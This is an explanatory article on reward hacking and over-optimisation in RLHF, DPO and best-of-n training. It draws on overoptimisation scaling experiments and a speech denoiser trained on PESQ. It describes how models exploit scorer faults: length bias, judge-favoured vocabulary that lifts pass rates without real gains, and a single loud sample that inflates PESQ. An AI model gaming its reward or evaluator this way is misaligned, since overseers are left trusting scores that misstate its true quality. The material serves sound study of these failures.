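# Proxy-reward divergence in preference-optimised text, speech and music models

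## How generative models are trained on a reward, and how the reward can mislead

A generative model produces text, speech, music or other media by sampling from a probability distribution learned from examples. Developers usually then score the model's outputs with a reward and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Nobody can write "a helpful answer" or "a natural voice" as a formula, so the reward is nearly always a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Proxy-reward divergence occurs when the score keeps improving but what it stands for does not.

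In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean voice model with a reward based largely on how accurately a speech recogniser could transcribe its speech. Transcription errors fell from 2.90% to 2.20% of characters, but listeners in a blind comparison ranked the retrained model last of nine systems, well below the version from before this training. Shin and colleagues attribute the low ranking to monotone delivery.

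Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in training. High scores and real quality go together at first, but harder optimisation moves the model towards kinds of output that were scarce in the data used to build the scorer. There, surface features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate the score. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal, or harms it. A model can do this without planning to. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that merely retaining high-scoring outputs can concentrate a model on its scorer's mistakes.

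### The training loop

Training starts from a model that already works. For a chatbot, this is a language model that has learned to imitate good answers. Shin and colleagues started from a voice model trained on about 36,000 hours of Korean speech and a further 18 hours of a single speaker. Developers keep one copy frozen as the reference model and train another, called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an action here is a complete output, such as an answer or a spoken sentence, and that the whole output usually receives a single reward. That output may contain hundreds of tokens, the small units of text or coded sound that the model emits one after another.

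In each round, the policy receives a batch of prompts and generates several outputs for each. A scorer gives every output a reward. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make outputs with higher rewards more probable and those with lower rewards less probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. The updated policy then generates the outputs for the next round.

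*M5-TTS* (2026) trains a multilingual voice model on batches of 32 prompts with eight candidate readings of each, or 256 utterances per batch. The reward combines a score for resemblance to the target speaker, weighted 1.0, with a score for pauses, weighted 0.5. A separate signal, also weighted 0.5, identifies where in the audio transcription errors occurred.

Because the policy generates its own training examples, the effects of small faults in the scorer can compound. If the scorer overrates a type of output that initially appears once in a thousand samples, that type can become common. People who tested the scorer on ordinary outputs may never have seen it.

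### Where the reward comes from

The most direct source of the reward is people, who read or hear two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, producing a preference pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written examples. But they are an imperfect record of quality, because raters often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between raters of 68% and 72% in two well-known language-model projects.

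Nobody can ask a human about every output in a long training run, so developers often fit a reward model: a network that predicts which output people would prefer and gives each one a score r. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of one point corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the network until the choices that people made are as probable as possible under this formula. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Some developers replace the human raters with another AI model. That is cheaper, but Wang and colleagues warn that the reward then inherits the judging model's blind spots.

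An automatic metric needs no raters. In mathematics and programming, it can be an answer checker or a set of tests. In speech, the common choices are word error rate (WER), character error rate (CER) and speaker similarity. WER and CER are the share of words or characters that a speech recogniser gets wrong compared with the intended text. Speaker similarity measures how close two recordings are in a speaker-recognition network's representation of voices. None of these directly measures prosody, which is the pitch movement, rhythm, pauses and emphasis of speech.

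To check whether the outputs really improved, researchers mostly rely on human listeners. A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of listeners' ratings, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. An Elo rating combines a system's wins and losses in many paired comparisons into one number. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. The Korean voice's ratings before and after training differed by 396 points.

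### The objective and its solution

Korbak and colleagues show that if training maximised reward alone, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or on a few outputs that tie for first place. This would happen even with a perfect reward, and the model would lose the variety that people want from it.

Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Writing π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model, the standard objective for a given prompt is

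maximise: expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs y that the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows fast when the policy often produces outputs that the reference model almost never would. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase reward. The size of β means little apart from the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

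The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Each output's probability under the optimal policy π* is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by the total Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Lambert proves this by rearranging the objective into −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z. The last term does not depend on the policy π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

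Physicists call the formula the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), work on language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds between two outputs by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards, so when β is small, even a tiny difference in reward changes the odds greatly.

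### PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-n

Real models have far too many possible outputs for anyone to compute Z, so practitioners approach the solution indirectly.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the standard optimiser in the early work on human feedback. It trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to predict how much reward to expect. Each update raises the probability of outputs that receive more reward than the critic predicted and lowers the probability of those that receive less. To keep a batch that scores well by chance from badly damaging the model, PPO also clips the update, so that once an output's probability has moved by more than a set ratio in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective.

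The critic takes a lot of compute and memory because it is often as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without it. GRPO draws several outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the rest. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines it, an output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four outputs with rewards 0.62, 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 have a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.064, so their advantages are about 0.47, 0.47, −1.72 and 0.78. The group mean is a rougher baseline than a good critic, with noise that shrinks as one over the square root of the group size, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). Dividing by the standard deviation also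 makes the advantages as large when the rewards barely differ as when they differ widely, so GRPO keeps pushing the model to raise a metric that has almost no room left to improve.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from preference pairs and needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around. Any policy is optimal for some reward, and that reward is β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and the constant cancels, which leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

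loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β · log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ),

where y_w is the preferred output and y_l the rejected one. Each update pushes up the probability of y_w and pushes down that of y_l, with more force where the policy's implied reward still orders the pair wrongly. No explicit score appears anywhere, but the policy still carries an implied one that it fitted to limited data, and Lambert notes that methods of this family remain prone to over-optimisation.

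Best-of-n involves no training. The system draws n outputs from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Wahi cites a proof by Beirami and colleagues that the resulting distribution lies at a KL divergence of at most log n − (n−1)/n from the reference model. For n = 100 that is about 3.6, so even a hundred draws per prompt can move the distribution only a limited distance, and whether that distance is safe depends on which distributions fall within that limit.

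### A worked example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small numerical example in which a model has three possible outputs for a prompt. Outputs A and B each have a reference probability of 0.49, and C has 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to a spurious feature on which C scores far above the others. The resulting rewards are 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C, so the worst output gets the highest reward.

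On samples from the reference model, the correlation between proxy reward and true quality is 0.88, so anyone who tested the proxy there would be pleased with it. The results below are from applying the exact solution at two values of β and best-of-n at two values of n.

| Setting | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
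| β = 0.05 | 0.892 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| β = 0.005 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Best of 4 | 0.865 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| Best of 100 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.867 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

At β = 0.05, the proxy works as intended. A's lead of 0.14 over B multiplies the odds in A's favour by exp(2.8), about 16, and nearly all of B's probability moves to A. C leads A by 0.02, which multiplies its odds by only exp(0.4), about 1.5. Because C started at odds of 1 to 24.5 against A, it remains unlikely. At β = 0.005, the same lead multiplies C's odds by exp(4), about 55, making C more than twice as likely as A. As β approaches zero, the probability of C approaches 1 and true quality approaches 0.4.

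Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the desired quality stops improving and starts to fall. The proxy column does not show where this happens, because its scores rise both before and after that point. Best-of-n sampling produces the same pattern without changing the model's weights. True quality peaks at four draws, and from nineteen draws onwards it is lower than the reference model's quality with no selection.

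Gans chose the numbers to show that such a reversal can happen, and they are not evidence of how often it does. Wahi, drawing on work by Khalaf and colleagues on selection methods, lists other patterns that can occur when optimising an imperfect proxy, including steady improvement and immediate decline. Which pattern occurs depends on where the proxy's errors lie relative to the outputs that optimisation favours.

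### Noisy, incomplete and foolable proxies

A proxy reward that overrates every output by the same amount does no harm, because the surplus cancels when the probabilities are renormalised, leaving the same policy that the true reward would have produced. The errors that matter are of several kinds, which discussions of "imperfect rewards" tend to conflate.

A noisy proxy is right on average, but its individual scores scatter around the truth, as ratings do when a panel of listeners disagrees. If each scoring brings fresh error, the error largely averages out over a long run and mainly slows training. Error that stays with a particular output is worse, because selection favours outputs whose scores are too high. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the value that an optimistic treatment of an uncertain reward places on an output as β times the logarithm of the average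 of exp(r/β), which is never less than the output's mean reward. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, this value exceeds the mean by s²/(2β). With s = 0.1, the excess is 0.1 at β = 0.05 and 1.0 at β = 0.005. Strong optimisation under this treatment therefore drifts towards the outputs whose rewards are most uncertain. Collecting more ratings for each output reduces the problem.

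Collecting more ratings does not fix an incomplete proxy, which may measure one quality perfectly but omit another that people care about. Even a perfectly measured word error rate, for example, does not score prosody. Omitting a quality from the reward does not by itself reduce that quality, however. If a lively and a flat reading of the same sentence have equal error rates, they receive equal rewards, so the exact solution keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model. Prosody suffers only if flat readings tend to score better than lively ones, or if training departs from the exact solution.

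A foolable proxy is designed to measure the right thing but is badly wrong on particular outputs, as Gans's proxy is on C. Learned reward models have this weakness. Korbak and colleagues note that they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a network to make a wrong judgement, and that language models under optimisation can exploit them. Wahi describes a production system in which an AI judge graded the reasons that another model gave for its findings. After an automated revision of that model's prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured, the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at identifying defects did not change. Running the same judge more times would not have exposed the problem, because its preference for those words was systematic.

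## Text answers optimised against a simulated judge

Gans's three-output example shows that hard optimisation can undo the gains of mild optimisation, but Gans chose the numbers. To observe this reversal in a real language model, researchers must measure true quality repeatedly during optimisation, and collecting human judgements each time is too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. It reported the first systematic measurement of over-optimisation in language models, and several later experiments reuse its design.

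### A reward model in place of people

The simulated judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues call it the gold reward model because the experiment treats its score as true quality. For each comparison, a language model wrote two answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled "preferred". Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 such comparisons, set a tenth aside for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxies learned only which answer had won each comparison, as they would from human preference pairs.

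They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against a proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored its answers with the gold model. They shifted all scores so that the unoptimised policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores so that one point equalled one standard deviation.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Out of a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Results for single prompts are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

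### The curve and its peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. They used the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a determines how fast quality improves at first, and b determines how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate when d is very small.

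For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, so the gold score peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the gold score peaks at b·exp(a/b − 1) when d = exp(a/b − 1). The reinforcement-learning curve declines more gently after its peak, keeping 61% of its gain at twice its own peak distance, whereas the best-of-n curve has lost all of its gain by the equivalent point.

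To place a given n on the best-of-n curve, Gao and colleagues used the formula

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n outputs and single draws can be derived by ranking all possible answers by proxy score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n outputs, or log n + (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

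If a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the peak lies at d = 2. That is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws to reach.

| Draws (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Four draws give nearly two thirds of the possible gain. After the peak, the gold score declines slowly as n increases, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The score would not return to zero until about 24 million draws. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, reinforcement learning would reach a peak gold score of 1.36 at d = 2.72, or a KL divergence of 7.4 nats.

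Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. The formula then predicted their new results well up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning in settings such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

The KL formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), although Gao and colleagues, like earlier researchers, treated it as exact. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The ranking argument fails there because the same output appears repeatedly among the draws. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely output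 is far below 1. Long answers usually meet this condition, since any exact wording is very improbable, so the correction matters mostly for prompts with short, predictable answers.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and also for the same deterioration. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and that drift also raises the KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

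### Why the score falls instead of levelling off

Ordinary noise in the proxy does not explain the decline. Suppose that the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise and that both follow bell curves centred on zero. Gao and colleagues show that an answer with proxy score c then has an expected gold score of

c · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, each extra proxy point adds two thirds of a gold point. The proxy overstates the improvement, but raising the proxy score always raises the gold score. This result can fail if the noise has heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible.

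Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. On such answers, a preference the proxy has learned, such as one for length, may no longer track quality. They associate this effect with the coefficient b, and the steady loss from noise with a coefficient a smaller than the proxy's own slope.

### Model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and could be optimised against for longer before the gold score fell. In the best-of-n experiments, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fitted every proxy size, and only *b* fell as the proxies grew. These trends let a developer estimate the peak for a large proxy from experiments on small ones.

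More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than collecting new ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

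Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the proxy's faults sooner. The larger policy started from a better level and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are weak evidence for a trend. Neither model was capable enough to manipulate its scorer deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating their results to models that are.

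Their result on the KL penalty is harder to reconcile with standard practice. With a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty's strength and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The penalty made the policy settle closer to that starting point, much as stopping the run early would have. At any given divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. This fits the exact solution of the penalised objective, which gives the highest possible proxy reward at a given divergence but no guarantee of true quality.

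Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with openly available models and flipped a quarter of the gold labels at random to imitate disagreement among raters. When they trained on a single reward model, a KL penalty did eliminate the decline, but only at a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

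Another option is to collect new comparisons during training and fit a new proxy each time. If a run of length d consists of k equal stages, each with a fresh proxy and the same coefficients, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gold score of b·d·log k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which also uses a gold reward model, reports that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and never removed the problem.

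### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate proxy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this protects it from over-optimisation, using summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 preference pairs, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a different function. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method, and used GPT-4 to judge how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

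Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Many runs of the largest model did best after training on only a quarter of the data. Developers could not have spotted the turning point from the loss or from the accuracy of the implied reward on preference pairs, because neither tracked the win rate among models of the same size.

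Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well. The rise and fall in win rate is therefore better established than its exact equation.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to preference pairs not determining how much probability unrated answers receive. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives the first two equal probability. Two raters compare those two and disagree, and nobody rates the third. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the policy gives the first two answers equal probability, whether that is 50% each or 0.1% each with the other 99.8% on the unrated answer. Real preference data covers a tiny part of all possible answers, so training can move probability onto unrated ones without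 increasing the loss. All three methods moved probability onto unrated answers in a small artificial environment with a single preference pair.

Length is the best-known feature that such training exaggerates. In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), answers averaged 278 characters before optimisation and 570 after best-of-16 selection, and both the human and the simulated judges preferred longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone explained more of DPO's implied reward in smaller models and when the policy had to stay close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to depart from the reference model, relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones.

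They also added a correction for length to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its win rates improved once they adjusted for length, but at small KL divergences it did worse than the uncorrected model. Win rates still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) offers a reason such fixes have limited success: reward models rely on several correlated surface features at once, including length, confidence and agreement with the user, so removing the reward for one can redirect optimisation to the others.

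### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons limits the gain in true reward. The theory assumes that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy chosen without information about the rewards gains nothing on average, and moving K nats away from it can gain at most σ√(2K). Since d is √K, this bound is linear in d, which matches the straight-line part of Gao's curves. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give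 no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the expected maximum of that many draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure that comes within a constant factor of the cap, with or without noise in the preferences.

Under this law, more data helps only a little. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 40%. Ten times as much data justifies a KL budget only 2.3 nats larger, which in best-of-n means about ten times as many draws.

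Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each amount of data, M, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method, √(log M) explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation.

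The evidence for the square root is not very firm. Plain log M explained 99.0% in the first comparison, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) with noisy labels and the smallest proxy. With the larger proxies, the square root fitted better by a statistically significant margin. The experiment does establish that gains grow about as slowly as a logarithm, far more slowly than any power of M that the team tried.

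The new law also replaces less of the old one than the paper's title suggests. It describes the maximum height of the quality curve but not the decline after it. In the theory, the proxy assigns every answer its correct expected reward given the data, so optimising it harder never lowers expected quality. Quality falls in Gao's curves because the proxies there are worse than this ideal. Aouad and colleagues also selected among existing answers, or reweighted them to imitate KL-penalised training, rather than training a policy.

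### A gold judge with its own blind spots

The gold judge in these experiments is also a model, and it may share mistakes with the proxies that learned from it. Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models as a reason why their results might not carry over to human judges. In their riddle example, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 30,000 was about a pothole. The gold model gave it 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge", so the experiment counted it as an improvement in quality.

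Shared errors of this kind are common. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared human preferences with those of four reward models trained on the same preference data, and found that the models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did. General-purpose language models acting as judges, which developers also use as rewards, differed most from people on length and vagueness.

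Where the proxy and gold model overrate the same answers, the gold score keeps rising after human ratings would have started to fall. These shared errors should make over-optimisation look milder, or later, than it is, though not always, since the gold model may also underrate answers that people like. The design can still isolate one cause of failure. Because the proxy is trained only to imitate the gold model, and the gold model can score every answer, a falling gold score shows that optimising against a learned imitation of a judge can lower the score from the judge itself. This holds even if the gold model's scores don't match human preferences. The number of nats at which the gold score peaks may not carry over to human judges and would need to be checked separately.

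Evidence from human ratings is sparser. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) used human ratings of 1,600 summaries as the measure of quality to predict. Adding a second-order term to a simple forecast of the human gain improved the forecast in 66.0% of random data splits when the proxy was a reward model and in 60.5% when it was a language-model judge. The experiment covers only slight optimisation, so it does not locate a peak in human ratings.

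Dubois and colleagues trained models on human comparisons, had crowdworkers judge the results, and found that win rates rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, the decline disappeared, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. This kind of GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human raters about as often as another human did, but it was more consistent, with a variability of 0.1 compared with 0.35 for human raters. The decline returned when they used 13 varied simulated raters and flipped a quarter of the training labels. A developer who relied on the single GPT-4 judge would have kept optimising long after human raters began to prefer the earlier model.

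## Noise removal trained on a speech quality score

Speech enhancement is the removal of noise from recorded speech, such as a phone call from a busy street. Developers usually train a network for this by adding noise to clean recordings and teaching the network to recover the originals. Because they have the originals, they can also score the quality of the network's output against them and train the network to raise that score.

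Training noise removal on a speech quality score is direct metric optimisation, without raters, preference pairs or a reward model. The proxy reward is a published formula that always gives the same recording the same score, so the score has no random error. Any gap between the score and what listeners hear comes from the formula, which makes this the simplest form of proxy-reward divergence.

### How PESQ computes a score

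The formula that researchers use most comes from a telephone standard, *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). It compares the received signal with the original to predict the mean opinion score that listeners would give the transmitted speech. The ITU deleted the standard as out of date in January 2024 and refers users to its successor, POLQA, but few researchers have switched. In *Navigating PESQ*, Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025) found over 4,600 Google Scholar results for PESQ for 2024 and little more than 100 for POLQA. They attribute PESQ's continued use mainly to its many free implementations.

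*End-to-End Multi-Task Denoising for the Joint Optimization of Perceptual Speech Metric* (Kim, El-Khamy and Lee, 2019) gives the calculation in a form suitable for training. The first step, level alignment, scales both recordings to the same average power so that a difference in volume doesn't count as a difference in quality. (The original standard also aligns them in time.) An auditory transform then cuts each recording into short frames, divides the sound in each frame into 49 frequency bands spaced roughly as in human hearing, and converts power into perceived loudness. During this transform, an equalisation step rescales each band of the clean recording towards the average power of that band in the processed one.

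The next step computes the disturbance, which is the difference in loudness between the two recordings in each band and frame. Differences below a quarter of the smaller loudness count as zero, and larger ones shrink by that amount. If the clean loudness is 8, a processed loudness of 9 adds nothing, and a loudness of 12 adds 2. A second tally, the asymmetric disturbance, covers only bands where the processed recording has at least about 2.5 times the power of the clean one, so added noise counts in both tallies while missing speech counts only in the first.

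The last stage combines the disturbances over time. Within each stretch of 20 frames it averages their sixth powers and takes the sixth root, so the worst frames dominate. One frame with a disturbance of 10 among nineteen perfect ones gives 6.1, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. The score is then

PESQ = 4.5 − 0.1 · (symmetric disturbance) − 0.0309 · (asymmetric disturbance),

and later versions of the standard map this number to the MOS scale.

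PESQ predicts listeners' ratings fairly well for systems not trained on it. Torcoli and colleagues found correlations between 0.73 and 0.85 in two listening tests of enhanced speech. In a third test, which included a system optimised on PESQ, the correlation was 0.28.

### A network trained only on PESQ

Some operations in PESQ have no usable gradient, so developers train on a modified copy. One popular copy, torch-pesq, leaves out time alignment and simplifies level alignment. With such a copy, the optimiser can calculate how a small change in each network weight would change the score, which gives it far more information than a single reward for a complete output.

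In *The PESQetarian*, De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained a network of about 30 million parameters with this copy as its only objective, to show what could go wrong. They also trained the same architecture to minimise squared error, the average squared difference between the output waveform and the clean one. The data came from VoiceBank-DEMAND, a standard benchmark of English sentences mixed with noise.

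| | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR (dB) | DNSMOS | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed noisy speech | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 | 2.69 | 8.3 |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 | 3.13 | 7.6 |
| Trained on PESQ (the PESQetarian) | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 | 2.06 | 8.5 |

SI-SDR, the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio, compares the energy of the speech in the output with the energy of everything else. At 18.8 dB the speech has about 76 times as much energy as the rest, and at −19.8 dB the rest has about 95 times as much as the speech. DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings without using a clean reference.

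A PESQ of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art on this benchmark. But the same recordings scored far below the noisy originals on POLQA, which the ITU designed for the same purpose. POLQA could score only 56% of the files because it needs about three seconds of speech. The speech recogniser made barely more errors on the processed recordings than on the unprocessed ones, so the words were mostly preserved.

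Ten audio experts then rated each version of ten recordings from 0 to 100, without knowing which version they were hearing. They rated the PESQetarian's output worst, below the noisy recordings it was supposed to clean. Of the trained models, the network trained on squared error was rated best. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute the low ratings to high-pitched artefacts that the PESQetarian adds.

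### The click trick

To expose more of PESQ's weaknesses, the team trained another network to raise PESQ while lowering SI-SDR, which rewarded it for distorting the speech as long as PESQ stayed high. This network began each recording with a click so loud that the speech after it was inaudible at any normal playback volume.

The click raises PESQ even without a network. Digital audio samples normally lie between −1 and 1, but the team set the first sample of each noisy test recording to 666 and left the rest unchanged. The average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on the benchmark's public leaderboard in June 2024, although the change removed no noise.

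The fault begins in level alignment, which estimates a recording's power from the sum of its squared samples. A three-second recording at 16,000 samples per second with a typical amplitude of 0.05 has a sum of squares of about 120. The click adds 666², or 443,556, so it accounts for more than 99.9% of the measured power, ignoring the filtering that precedes the sum. When the program scales the recording to bring this total to the standard level, it makes the speech and noise about 60 times too quiet.

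De Oliveira and colleagues found that this error makes PESQ severely underestimate the disturbance. Kim and colleagues' formulas suggest two reasons. Noise that has become very quiet no longer exceeds the power of the clean recording in any band, so the asymmetric disturbance disappears. Equalisation also scales the clean recording down towards the quiet one, which shrinks the remaining differences in loudness.

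The click counts fully towards the level but adds nothing to the disturbance, though it should add an enormous amount. Before computing the spectrum of a frame, the program multiplies the frame by a Hann window, a curve that rises from zero to one and falls back to zero. The click is in the first sample of the recording, where the curve is zero, so the window removes it before the spectrum is computed.

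The team also found a patch, which replaces the sum of squares with the 85th percentile of the squared samples, multiplied by the number of samples. One extreme value hardly moves a percentile, so the click no longer works, and the patched score still has a correlation of 0.973 with real PESQ on the test set. But the patch doesn't address the high-pitched artefacts that gave the PESQetarian its score of 3.82.

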